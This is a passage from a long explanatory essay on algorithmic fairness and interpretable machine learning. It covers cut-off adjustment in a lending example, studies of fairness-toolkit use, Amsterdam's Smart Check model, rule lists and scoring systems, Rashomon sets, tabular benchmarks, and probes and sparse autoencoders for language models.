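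After training, the lender can change how it uses the network's scores without changing the network. Suppose it accepts applicants from group B with a predicted risk of up to 0.30 instead of 0.20. It now approves 32 of the group's 40 members who would repay and 24 of the 60 who would not.

| | Group A | Group B, same bar | Group B, lower bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60% | 30% | 56% |
| Approved among people who would repay | 80% | 50% | 80% |
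| Approved among people who wouldn't | 30% | 17% | 40% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 67% | 57% |

The approval gap among repayers has closed, and the overall gap has shrunk from 30 points to 4. Equalized odds still fails, because the lender now approves 40% of the people in group B who won't repay, compared with 30% in group A. The lower bar produces 26 more loans, of which borrowers repay 12 and default on 14, so it has drawbacks for group B too.

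The last row has become more unequal, and some inequality there is unavoidable. If the lender approved 80% of repayers and 30% of the others in both groups, it would satisfy equalized odds exactly. But only 32 of the 50 people it approved in group B (64%) would repay, a lower share than in group A, because fewer people in group B repay overall. When the groups' repayment rates differ, an imperfect model can't equalize both the error rates and the share of approved applicants who repay.

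Changing the cut-offs does very well in tests, though it may sound cruder than retraining. Moritz Hardt helped introduce the method in 2016, and hundreds of later papers proposed methods that were supposed to improve on it. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on six datasets, five of them from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. For each of those five, they trained 1,000 models using 20 combinations of training algorithm and fairness method, took the one with the most accurate scores, and varied its cut-offs by racial group. At every level of equalized odds, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as all the others.

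Cruz and Hardt think earlier papers often made unequal comparisons, in which a new fairness method could look better just because its underlying model was more accurate. To remove that advantage, they "unprocessed" each corrected model by choosing new cut-offs for each group that maximized accuracy, with no fairness limit. This shows how good the model's scores were before anyone traded accuracy for fairness.

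The tests didn't cover images or text. Group cut-offs also require the lender to use each applicant's group in the decision, which discrimination law may forbid. But if a lender can use them and only wants to equalise error rates, they are the best available method for tabular data, and they leave the black box unchanged.

### What the lender still doesn't know

None of this explains why half of group B's reliable borrowers scored too low to get a loan. Their credit files may be shorter, which would give the network less information. Or the network may penalise something that is common in group B but has little to do with repayment, such as having few open accounts. The lower bar could produce the same 32 and 24 approvals in either case, but the lender would need more information about applicants to fix the first problem and a different model to fix the second.

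To approve 80% of repayers in each group, the lender also has to approve 40% of non-repayers in group B but only 30% in group A. At that level, the network is worse at separating repayers from non-repayers in group B. A new cut-off can't fix this because it doesn't change how the network ranks applicants.

Retraining can change the order, but the lender gets thousands of new parameters in a formula of the same shape. An engineer who compared them with the old ones would probably find changes almost everywhere and still couldn't say which of the 23 features had put group B at a disadvantage. The network can become fairer by every metric while remaining just as opaque. The same methods also work on readable models, and reweighing the data for a points formula would produce another points formula.

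This supports the premise that fairness toolkits leave the model as hard to understand as before. But a tool can equalise approvals without making the model easier to understand, so the objection is weaker than it sounds. The more serious problem is that the lender may assume nothing more needs to be done once the numbers are corrected.

The numbers are also only as reliable as the outcome data used to calculate them. Fairlearn's maintainers give the example of a company that trains a résumé-screening model on its managers' past job evaluations. If the managers rated women unfairly, the model can predict the ratings accurately and still be unfair. The maintainers say that gathering better data or monitoring the system after launch may help more than changing how the model is trained.

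The lender also has repayment records only for people who got loans. If its loan officers used to reject most applicants from group B, the 100 past borrowers from that group may not be representative of the people applying now.

### How developers use the toolkits

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched 11 practitioners think aloud as they tried AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn for the first time. All of them had encountered fairness problems at work. Beforehand, each had built a model from the records of about 650 Portuguese school pupils to help decide who should get extra tutoring.

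Nine of the 11 assumed sex was a sensitive feature. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive features, and none of the seven considered whether other features might act as proxies for them. Fairlearn's documentation warns against this. In the United States, for example, ZIP code is well correlated with race, so a model can pick up race even when race is left out of the data. Deleting the race column also makes it harder to check how the model treats each group.

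The toolkits also influenced which problem people chose to solve. Seven participants set out to predict a number, but five switched to predicting a category after seeing that the toolkits supported this better. Most copied example code directly, and only one tried to work out what the choice of metric or sensitive feature implied. Deng and colleagues also surveyed 56 practitioners, though only 21 answered every section. Of the 24 who answered a question about how they would handle a fairness issue at work, 14 said they would look for the fastest available solution.

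Toolkits can still make people notice fairness problems. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, gave 30 practitioners modelling tasks based on medical data. The ten who had no experience with fairness methods didn't think about fairness on their own in the first task. After a tutorial on a fairness toolkit, they began discussing unfair outputs and the trade-offs between metrics.

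But six of those ten used the toolkit uncritically, as did four of the nine people with moderate experience and two of the 11 with the most. They ran every metric without asking whether it suited the problem, and accepted a model once certain values, often picked arbitrarily, looked good enough. One participant said that "fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox". The people who chose metrics to suit the case had usually learned about fairness by talking to researchers or colleagues from other fields, which suggests that better software alone won't prevent uncritical use.

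Public code gives some idea of how developers use fairness toolkits outside of research studies. For *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, Cannavale, Voria and colleagues searched GitHub in March 2025 and found 1,096 repositories that imported a fairness toolkit. About half were teaching materials or code for reproducing research papers. Only 31 looked like practical machine-learning projects, and 20 remained after the researchers removed copies and code that never ran. These 20 contained 106 calls to the toolkits, of which 99 measured or displayed unfairness and 7 were meant to reduce it.

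Only four projects had ever used a method for reducing unfairness. The median lifetime of that code was 140 days, compared with about 620 for the metrics. The comparison probably exaggerates how quickly developers gave up on these methods, because code that nobody removed counts as ending with the project's last recorded change. Developers added the methods a year or two after the metrics, which left less time before that cutoff.

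The sample is also weaker than "real projects" suggests. Nineteen of the 20 repositories had two or fewer stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and two have what looks like a university course code in their names. Das and colleagues used broader criteria. They kept 204 repositories, including ones made for learning, and found that the use of both metrics and corrections was growing. Developers seem to try corrections fairly often in exercises and experiments, but there is little public evidence that they keep them in working software, and neither study covered companies' private code.

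Interviews inside companies are more encouraging. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies. Those from before about 2023 mostly describe fairness testing as improvised, often after a public incident. Many later ones describe established procedures and wider use of toolkits, although staff still lack training and tools that suit their daily work. Most of these studies rely on practitioners' own accounts, and only two ran controlled experiments.

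Rudin's supporters might say that fairness toolkits treat the symptoms of a black box. Public code suggests that many developers don't get as far as using them to correct bias.

### A readable model that was unfair

A model can be unfair or opaque without being both, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications needed investigation. Smart Check was neither secret nor especially complex. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city chose an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable kind of model that adds up a curve for each feature. It used 15 features, none of which explicitly stated an applicant's gender or racial background. The city described the model in the Dutch government's public register, algoritmes.overheid.nl, and gave the journalists the code when they asked.

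The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, which was 17.7% for people without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% for Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Dutch citizens fared worse on another metric, the share of flags that were wrong, which was 39.6% for them and 33.3% for everyone else.

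The city then reweighted the training data by nationality, in much the same way as the lender. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared, though the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on real applications, and the bias reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, although the aim was to reduce them, and the city shelved it that November.

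Lighthouse Reports has a plausible explanation for the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants, so the cut-off was probably too low. It has no comparable explanation for why the bias reversed, even though the model was readable. The curves show how the model scores an application, but the rate of wrongful flags also depends on who applies and on how officials judge each case, and the city admitted that those judgments were open to interpretation.

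Amsterdam found both biases by comparing outcomes between groups, a method that would have worked just as well on a neural network. ProPublica did the same with COMPAS without seeing its formula. An outcome audit can therefore detect discrimination in a model that nobody understands, if the auditor has reliable data on outcomes and knows each person's group.

### Whether explanations reveal unfairness

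Many researchers nevertheless expect explanations to expose or reduce unfairness. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines 175 papers and sorts their claims into seven types. Some papers treat explanations as necessary for fairness, and others treat them as sufficient. The survey rejects both views, because an auditor can compare approval rates across groups without any explanation, and people can fully understand a model and still find it unfair.

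Several of the papers used LIME or SHAP to check how heavily a model relies on a sensitive feature, and took a low value as a sign of fairness. Deck and colleagues point out that a low value is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal treatment of groups. In the lender's case, suppose the network never receives the applicant's group but relies on postcodes, and the two groups live in different areas. The marginal SHAP value for group would be zero, but the 30-point gap would remain.

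Now suppose the lender lowers the approval threshold for group B. The applicant's group directly changes some decisions, so an attribution for the whole procedure would include it as a factor. But applicants who would repay now have the same chance of approval in both groups. An auditor who looked only at attributions would pass the original system and object to the corrected one.

Explanations can also change how fair a decision seems without making it fairer. One experiment that Deck and colleagues cite found that people judged fairness mainly by whether the outcome was good for them. In another, explanations increased trust and perceived fairness even when the scenario suggested that the model was unfair. An explanation method that is less accurate for one group than for another is itself a source of unequal treatment.

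The case for explanations is stronger when the complaint is about how the lender reached its decision. Equal approval rates don't show that the lender judged anyone on relevant grounds, and an applicant may reasonably object to losing points for her postcode even if her group does well overall. Deck and colleagues think that post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP reveal little about how a decision was reached, and that perhaps only intrinsically interpretable models can reveal it. They largely agree with Rudin on this.

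An auditor with access to the network can change only the entry for an applicant's group and run the network again to find out whether it uses group directly. Finding out that it uses postcodes as a proxy for group is harder, because she first has to suspect postcodes. With a points formula, she could see postcodes listed among the factors.

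## How are interpretable models built, and do they cost accuracy?

An auditor can see the factors in a points formula because its designers limited what the training algorithm could produce. Designers can restrict the algorithm's search to formulas with a readable shape, penalise long formulas, or both. For tabular data, they mostly use rule lists, decision trees, scoring systems, or generalized additive models.

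A search restricted to interpretable models can never fit the training data better than an unrestricted search, but the model it finds may be just as accurate on new cases, which researchers have to measure.

### Rule lists and decision trees

A rule list is a series of if-then rules. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that applies. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin prints one that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS, for "certifiably optimal rule lists", learned it from the Broward County records:

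1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This is the whole model. It predicts arrest for a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences because the second rule applies to her, though the first covers only men. Once she turns 24 with the same record, only the last line applies, and the model predicts no arrest. It also predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record, but not for a woman of the same age and record. Anyone who finds that unfair can point to the rule responsible.

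CORELS searches for the rule list f that minimises

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f)

The designer chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error by at least one percentage point. For a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions, the size can be the number of end points, or leaves.

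Minimising this is hard because there are too many possible lists to try them all. Older methods add one condition at a time, whichever helps most at that step, and later prune those that turn out not to help. Suppose borrowers default only when they have exactly one of two problems. If the four combinations are equally common, neither problem predicts anything alone, so these methods have no reason to start with either. Rudin says that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would do. When one of them performs badly, it is also hard to tell whether the cause is the search or the restriction to readable models.

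CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out whole groups of lists without testing them. In under a minute, it found a list for the Broward County data and proved that no other list had a lower total.

### Scoring systems

A scoring system gives whole-number points for a few facts and adds them up. Doctors have written hundreds of them by hand. The algorithm RiskSLIM learns them from data by choosing points b₁ to bₚ, each a whole number from −10 to 10, to minimise

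average over past cases of ln(1 + exp(−y × (b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ))) + λ × (number of non-zero points)

Here y is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The first part is the usual error measure for a model that predicts probabilities. It is small when people who had the event score high and the others score low.

If each of 23 features can take one of 21 point values, there are more than 10³⁰ possible combinations. Rudin reports that the shortcut of training an ordinary logistic regression and rounding its coefficients tends to lose accuracy. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a score by hand. RiskSLIM can find the best or nearly best score within a few minutes if the number of features is moderate, regardless of the number of cases.

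Rudin's slides for a talk, also called *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, show 2HELPS2B, a score that predicts seizures in critically ill patients from a recording of brain activity. A patient gets two points for brief rhythmic discharges and one point each for a prior seizure, epileptiform discharges and three other features of the recording.

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
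|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | Under 5% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A patient with a prior seizure and brief rhythmic discharges scores 3, which corresponds to a 50% risk. Each point adds 1 to the log-odds, so the table comes from the formula risk = 1/(1 + exp(3 − score)). A doctor who knows something that isn't in the database can see how much one more point would change the risk and adjust the estimate.

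According to the slides, 2HELPS2B is as accurate as black-box models, and researchers validated it on 2,111 patients from several hospitals. Hospitals that adopted it cut monitoring time per patient by 63.6%. That is good evidence that a six-line model can be useful, though an equally accurate black box might have saved as much time.

### Generalized additive models

A generalized additive model, or GAM, adds up one curve per feature. For a lender predicting a default probability p, the model is

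ln(p/(1 − p)) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where β is a constant and the curves f can have any shape. The points model that Rudin's team entered in the FICO contest is of this kind.

Explainable boosting machines (EBMs), the GAMs in Microsoft's InterpretML, build their curves from small decision trees. The algorithm starts with flat curves. It fits a tree to the model's errors using only the first feature, and adds a small part of the tree's output to that feature's curve. It then does the same for each of the other features in turn, and cycles through the whole list many times. No tree uses more than one feature, so the software can add up all the trees for a feature such as utilization and draw the result as one stepped line.

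Separate curves can't represent interactions between features. The lender's formula, −7.5 + 4ab + 3d + 2.5q, includes an interaction because it adds 4 points only when a short history and high utilization occur together. EBMs therefore allow terms for pairs of features, which people can read as heat maps. With one such term, an EBM could match the lender's formula exactly. But 23 features form 253 pairs, and the algorithm has to choose a few of them.

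In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) make that choice with a black box. They train an opaque model on the same data, use a post-hoc method to find which features it combines, and add the most frequent combinations to an EBM. This is a good use of post-hoc explanation because a mistake does little damage. If the method picks a useless combination, the EBM doesn't get more accurate, and nobody receives the explanation as the reason for a decision.

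### Readable models can still mislead

Adding terms makes a GAM harder to follow. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the heat maps EBMs use for pairs of features are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each heat map to the shape of a single lopsided hill. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as GAMs without pairs and nearly as accurate as GAMs with them. Rule lists and scoring systems also get harder to follow as they get longer. Nobody could say what a list of 200 rules does overall, even though each rule is easy to read.

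Even a formula with two terms can mislead. Suppose repayment depends only on an applicant's regular salary, s. Her credit file doesn't list the salary. It lists her total income last year, x₁ = s + n, where n is a one-off bonus, and it lists the bonus separately, x₂ = n. Suppose also that bonuses are unrelated to salary and to repayment. The best formula for her salary is then

x₁ − x₂ = (s + n) − n = s

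Like the box in the parcel example, the bonus doesn't help predict the outcome by itself, but the formula has to subtract it. If salaries and bonuses vary by the same amount, total income alone accounts for only half of the variation in salary, while the two features together account for all of it. Statisticians call the bonus, x₂, a suppressor variable.

An applicant who earned $50,000, including a $10,000 bonus, might see the minus sign and conclude that the lender counts bonuses against people. But if she had turned the bonus down, her total income would also have fallen by $10,000 and her score wouldn't have changed. She would have misread a completely transparent formula by looking at one weight in isolation.

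A readable model can also be accurate but dangerous to use, because its accuracy may depend on precautions that the lender later drops. Suppose the lender used to give every borrower with a past bankruptcy a personal adviser who helped them keep up their payments. Few of these borrowers defaulted, so a model trained on the records treats a bankruptcy as a sign of low risk. If the lender relies on the model and stops paying for advisers, more of these borrowers will default.

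A neural network would learn the same pattern from the same records. But with a GAM, an employee can look at the curve for bankruptcies, see it drop where she would expect it to rise, find out why, and redraw it. Testing on past records wouldn't expose the problem. The repaired model would do worse on them, so a comparison of accuracy would favour the dangerous model.

### Why an accurate simple model might exist

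Rudin's case for expecting accurate interpretable models rests on the Rashomon set, which takes its name from Kurosawa's film about conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

R(F, θ) = all models f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ

F is a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. L is the error on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is a margin that the researcher chooses. The Rashomon set contains every model in F whose error is at most L(f̂) + θ. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of F.

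Suppose a lender has records of 100 past borrowers and uses only two facts about them.

| High utilization | Several inquiries | Borrowers | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40 | 4 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 6 |
| No | Yes | 10 | 5 |
| Yes | Yes | 40 | 30 |

A rule either approves or refuses each of the four groups, so there are 16 possible rules. The best make 23 mistakes, counting both defaulters they approve and repayers they refuse. With a margin of two percentage points, the Rashomon set contains every rule that makes up to 25 mistakes. Four rules do, so the ratio is 4/16, or one quarter. Two of the four use only one fact.

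Rudin argues that interpretable models can often match the accuracy of more complex ones. Finite data usually can't identify a single best model, so many different models perform about equally well. If this group of models is large and varied enough, it probably includes some that a simpler model can closely imitate, which makes the simpler model accurate too.

The argument needs assumptions about how well simple models can approximate complicated ones, which Semenova and colleagues take from approximation theory. Models can be treated as points in a space where nearby models make similar predictions. If the Rashomon set contains every model within some distance δ of a central one, and every model in F has a simple model within δ of it, then the simple model nearest to the central one is in the set.

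A large Rashomon set doesn't guarantee a simple accurate model, because the set could consist of minor variations on one complicated model. For example, if borrowers default when they have exactly one of two problems, every accurate rule has to take both into account, however many accurate rules there are. Rudin is fairly open about this, presenting the argument as a reason to expect simple models and saying she suspects that large Rashomon sets are common.

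Measuring the set directly is difficult, so Rudin and colleagues recommend instead running several standard algorithms, such as random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. If they all perform about equally well, the set is probably large, and the harder search for a simple model is worthwhile.

Semenova and colleagues also tested increasingly complex models on 52 public datasets. In every one, the error first fell while the Rashomon ratio stayed level or rose. Then the error levelled off and the ratio fell, so extra complexity added many more bad models than good ones. They found that this turning point was often a good place to stop adding complexity.

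### Accurate models with contradictory explanations

All four rules in the lender's Rashomon set reject an applicant with both high utilization and several inquiries, but the advice she would get depends on which rule the lender uses.

| Rule | Mistakes per 100 | What would get her the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse for high utilization | 23 | Lower utilization |
| Refuse for several inquiries | 25 | Fewer inquiries |
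| Refuse for either problem | 23 | Fixing both |
| Refuse only for both problems | 25 | Fixing either one |

Each answer accurately reflects the rule behind it. We can't tell from the records which rule is right, because a difference of two mistakes in 100 could easily be due to chance. An applicant with only high utilization is even worse off, because two of the rules would approve her and two would refuse her.

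The same thing happens with real GAMs. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared GAM algorithms on ten datasets, including COMPAS and hospital records, and showed that they can reveal different patterns in the same data. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) proposes letting users choose the GAM they find easiest to read, since many have similar accuracy. Rudin also sees this variety as an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes sense to them.

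An interpretable model shows a loan applicant the real reason for the lender's decision, but another equally accurate model could have given a different reason or even a different decision. A large Rashomon set (many models with similar accuracy) therefore makes any particular model harder to justify, even though it makes an interpretable one easier to find.

### The evidence from rearrest and credit

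Rudin mainly compares COMPAS with the CORELS rule list. On the Broward County data, the two have similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions, although the rule list uses three inputs and COMPAS uses more than 130. She adds that standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predict rearrest about equally well, across many definitions of rearrest and many types of crime.

The first comparison is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS but a weak test of whether black boxes are more accurate in general. The rule list matched a hand-designed questionnaire, not the best model a computer could have trained on the same records. The second comparison is more relevant. Rearrest may be hard to predict from this kind of data, in which case a more complex model would be little more accurate.

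For the FICO contest, Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the black boxes. This comparison is better evidence because both kinds of model were trained on the same data for the same task.

Older work by the statistician David Hand, cited in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. Whether the remaining few per cent matter depends on what the model is for.

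Rudin also argues that interpretability can improve accuracy. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy records that included cable accounts dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The large improvements came when her team read a model, noticed errors in the data or false assumptions about it, fixed them and retrained. Their most accurate models were sparse.

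### The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful public test of these claims. Its 51 datasets, chosen from 1,053 used in earlier research, represent real prediction tasks on tabular data and have between 500 and 250,000 training rows. The leaderboard includes EBMs and linear models, but no rule lists or whole-number scoring systems.

The leaderboard ranks methods by Elo, the rating system from chess. A method that leads another by G points has an expected chance of 1/(1 + 10^(−G/400)) of beating it on a dataset, so a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%. The leaderboard also reports "improvability", the share of a method's error that would disappear if the user switched to the best method for each dataset.

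When the benchmark started, the strongest methods included boosted trees, such as the popular XGBoost and LightGBM. Boosted trees are black boxes that add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, each with many features. Tabular foundation models have since overtaken them. These are transformers that developers train in advance on huge numbers of tables, often synthetic ones. A lender gives the model its past records and a new application, and gets a prediction without training anything.

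Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a foundation model with 220 million parameters. Such models may be even harder to follow than the lender's neural network, because each prediction also depends on all the past records the model takes in. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found some orderly structure inside an earlier version, but still describes how that version works as opaque.

The Elo ratings below are from October 2026, as reproduced in *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on a competing model. To illustrate the differences, the last two columns give rough conversions of the improvability figures, assuming a task where the EBM, given one defaulter and one repayer, can tell which is which 80% of the time.

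| Model | Elo | Chance of beating the EBM on a dataset | Pairs ranked correctly, out of 100 | Defaulters approved among 8,000 loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 76 | About 490 |
| EBM | 1,254 | – | 80 | About 425 |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 65% | 81 | About 415 |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 71% | 81 | About 410 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | 97% | 83 | About 375 |

The last column assumes that the lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 would default, and approves the 8,000 with the lowest predicted risk. It also assumes that the risk scores of defaulters and repayers follow bell curves of equal width.

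Choosing an interpretable model over boosted trees sacrifices a little accuracy. The lender that uses an EBM instead of LightGBM takes on roughly 15 more bad loans in 8,000. TabPFN-3.5 almost always beats the EBM, but the difference here is modest, at about 50 bad loans. If each default costs the lender $10,000, that is $500,000. The lender would have to weigh this against what it might lose through unnoticed errors in the black box.

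The table also shows that much of the accuracy loss attributed to interpretability comes from using models that are too simple. Switching from a linear model to an EBM avoids about 65 bad loans, more than switching from the EBM to TabPFN-3.5 does.

### Where black boxes are furthest ahead

The averages hide large differences between tasks. On the 13 TabArena datasets that involve predicting a number, the EBM's improvability is 16.4%, compared with 11.1% for XGBoost and 2.8% for TabPFN-3.5. For tasks that involve predicting a category, the published averages imply a much smaller gap between the EBM and XGBoost, about two percentage points.

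Jia and colleagues got a different result when predicting numbers from small tables, with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten features. Among six models, the EBM had an average rank of 2.26, ahead of XGBoost at 3.30 but behind an earlier version of TabPFN at 1.63. Jia's co-author Rich Caruana helped develop EBMs, and the EBM in this test used interactions that TabPFN helped select. Still, small tables plausibly suit EBMs, since models have less opportunity to learn complicated patterns from them. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise describes GAMs as competitive on small tables and weaker where the outcome depends on combinations of many features.

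The choice of interpretable method also matters. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation, were consistently the best at predicting numbers. Methods that explicitly minimise a model's size took significantly longer to train, as expected given the difficulty of the search.

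TabArena probably makes EBMs look slightly more accurate than the ones a lender would print. The 1,254 rating is for a blend of many EBMs with different settings, each trained on several portions of the data. With default settings, but still averaged over those portions, the EBM is rated 1,192, about the same as the default versions of XGBoost (1,209) and LightGBM (1,184). A lender that doesn't tune its models therefore loses almost no accuracy by choosing the EBM over either. CatBoost, another boosted-tree method, is rated well above all three at 1,361 without tuning.

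TabArena may also favour black boxes because Erickson and colleagues didn't let anyone improve the features after looking at a model, which they acknowledge could change the rankings. Rudin credits this process for her results on the electrical grid, so TabArena can't confirm or refute her claim that interpretability helps accuracy in practice.

TabArena also splits its data at random, while a lender trains on past applicants and predicts future ones. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark of 142 datasets, includes splits by time and by group, such as predicting for a hospital the model has never seen. TabPFN-3.5 still leads there, but the ratings in the *TabAbax* report imply that it would beat a tuned LightGBM on 79% of datasets, compared with 93% on TabArena. Prior Labs reports that tuned neural networks remain better than its own model on the time-based, grouped and very large datasets. Those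 networks are also black boxes, and neither report includes EBMs in its BeyondArena results, so it isn't clear how much of the gap would remain.

The leading models keep changing. By November, a newer version of LimiX-2, another foundation model, ranked first among 109 entries on TabArena, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026). Some researchers are trying to get the benefits of these models in a form people can read. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a 2024 foundation model that takes in a table and outputs the curves of a GAM.

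When Rudin wrote in 2018 that there was often no significant difference in accuracy on data like this, interpretable models were mainly competing with boosted trees, and against them she was close to right. Foundation models have since made her claim harder to defend as a generalisation, although it may still hold for a particular dataset, as it did for FICO's. Because the result may depend on the dataset, her milder proposal, that anyone introducing a black box should have to report how accurate the interpretable methods were, now looks better. A lender can train an EBM and a black box on its own records, test both on later applicants, and count the extra defaults.

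## Does the comparison carry over to large language models?

A lender needs a table of features to compare an EBM with a neural network. Suppose it also asks applicants for a letter about any missed payments. A letter has no columns, so the lender can't apply a points formula to it and might use a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. The lender then has to explain that model after training or find one built to be easier to understand.

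A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and each layer of the network updates these lists. From the final hidden state h, the model calculates a score, or logit, for every token y that could come next:

ℓ_y = h · W_y

W_y is a list of parameters for token y, and a higher logit makes y more likely. The last step, computing the logit from W_y and h, uses only multiplication and addition, but the numbers in h have no labels, and billions of parameters may have gone into producing them.

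LIME and SHAP alter a model's input and measure how the output changes. Someone with the model's parameters can also read its hidden states, change them while the model is running, and observe the effect.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a model's hidden states. The lender could collect the hidden states for 1,000 letters and train a probe to predict each writer's sex. If the probe is accurate, the hidden states contain information about sex, but the model may not use it. Suppose a hidden state had two numbers, h₁ for income and h₂ for sex, and the model's score were 3h₁. The probe could predict sex perfectly from h₂, but changing h₂ would not change the score.

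*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Guide Labs, cites experiments in which probes accurately recovered information even from randomised representations of words. With access to the internals, the lender can at least follow up by changing h₂ and running the model again. But it needs a new probe for each fact it thinks to look for, and will miss any others.

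Sparse autoencoders search without a list of suspects. They rest on the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than its hidden state has numbers, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of possible hidden states. An autoencoder tries to rebuild each hidden state x from a few such directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The d's are directions that the autoencoder learns, and the z's are their strengths for this token. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total strength, which keeps most of the z's at zero. Researchers then name a direction by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. They have found directions for DNA sequences, legal terms and, in Claude 3 Sonnet, the Golden Gate Bridge.

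An autoencoder can rebuild the hidden states well without finding the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial hidden states, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three recovered just 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth, called TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the directions the autoencoders found were common ones, which is a problem for an auditor, who may be looking for something the model rarely does.

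The true directions in a real language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately restricted ones, mainly on Google's Gemma 2 2B. In one restricted version, the directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A third version fixed the part of the autoencoder that determines which texts activate which direction.

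| Test | Fully trained | Directions kept near random | Directions fixed at random | Activation patterns fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of a label in predicting which texts activate the direction (chance is 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept from one direction (chance is 0.5) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
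| Success in editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The third row describes the most serious problem. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, some will match a concept such as sentiment by chance, so a match is weak evidence that the model uses that direction in its computation.

The comparison is less damning in the second column of results, where the directions weren't fully random. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has a component of length 0.6 perpendicular to that starting point, and training determines which way that component points. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, that leaves plenty of room to learn. When the directions were completely fixed, reconstruction and editing were clearly worse. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate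 autoencoders, not a verdict on autoencoders themselves.

Another problem is that autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points find different sets of directions. An auditor might find a direction for the writer's sex with one autoencoder and miss it with another, even though the language model is the same.

### Circuits

Probes and autoencoders usually describe the hidden states at one point in the network. To explain how the model gets from input to output, researchers look for circuits, which are subsets of the network's neurons and connections that are enough to produce some behaviour.

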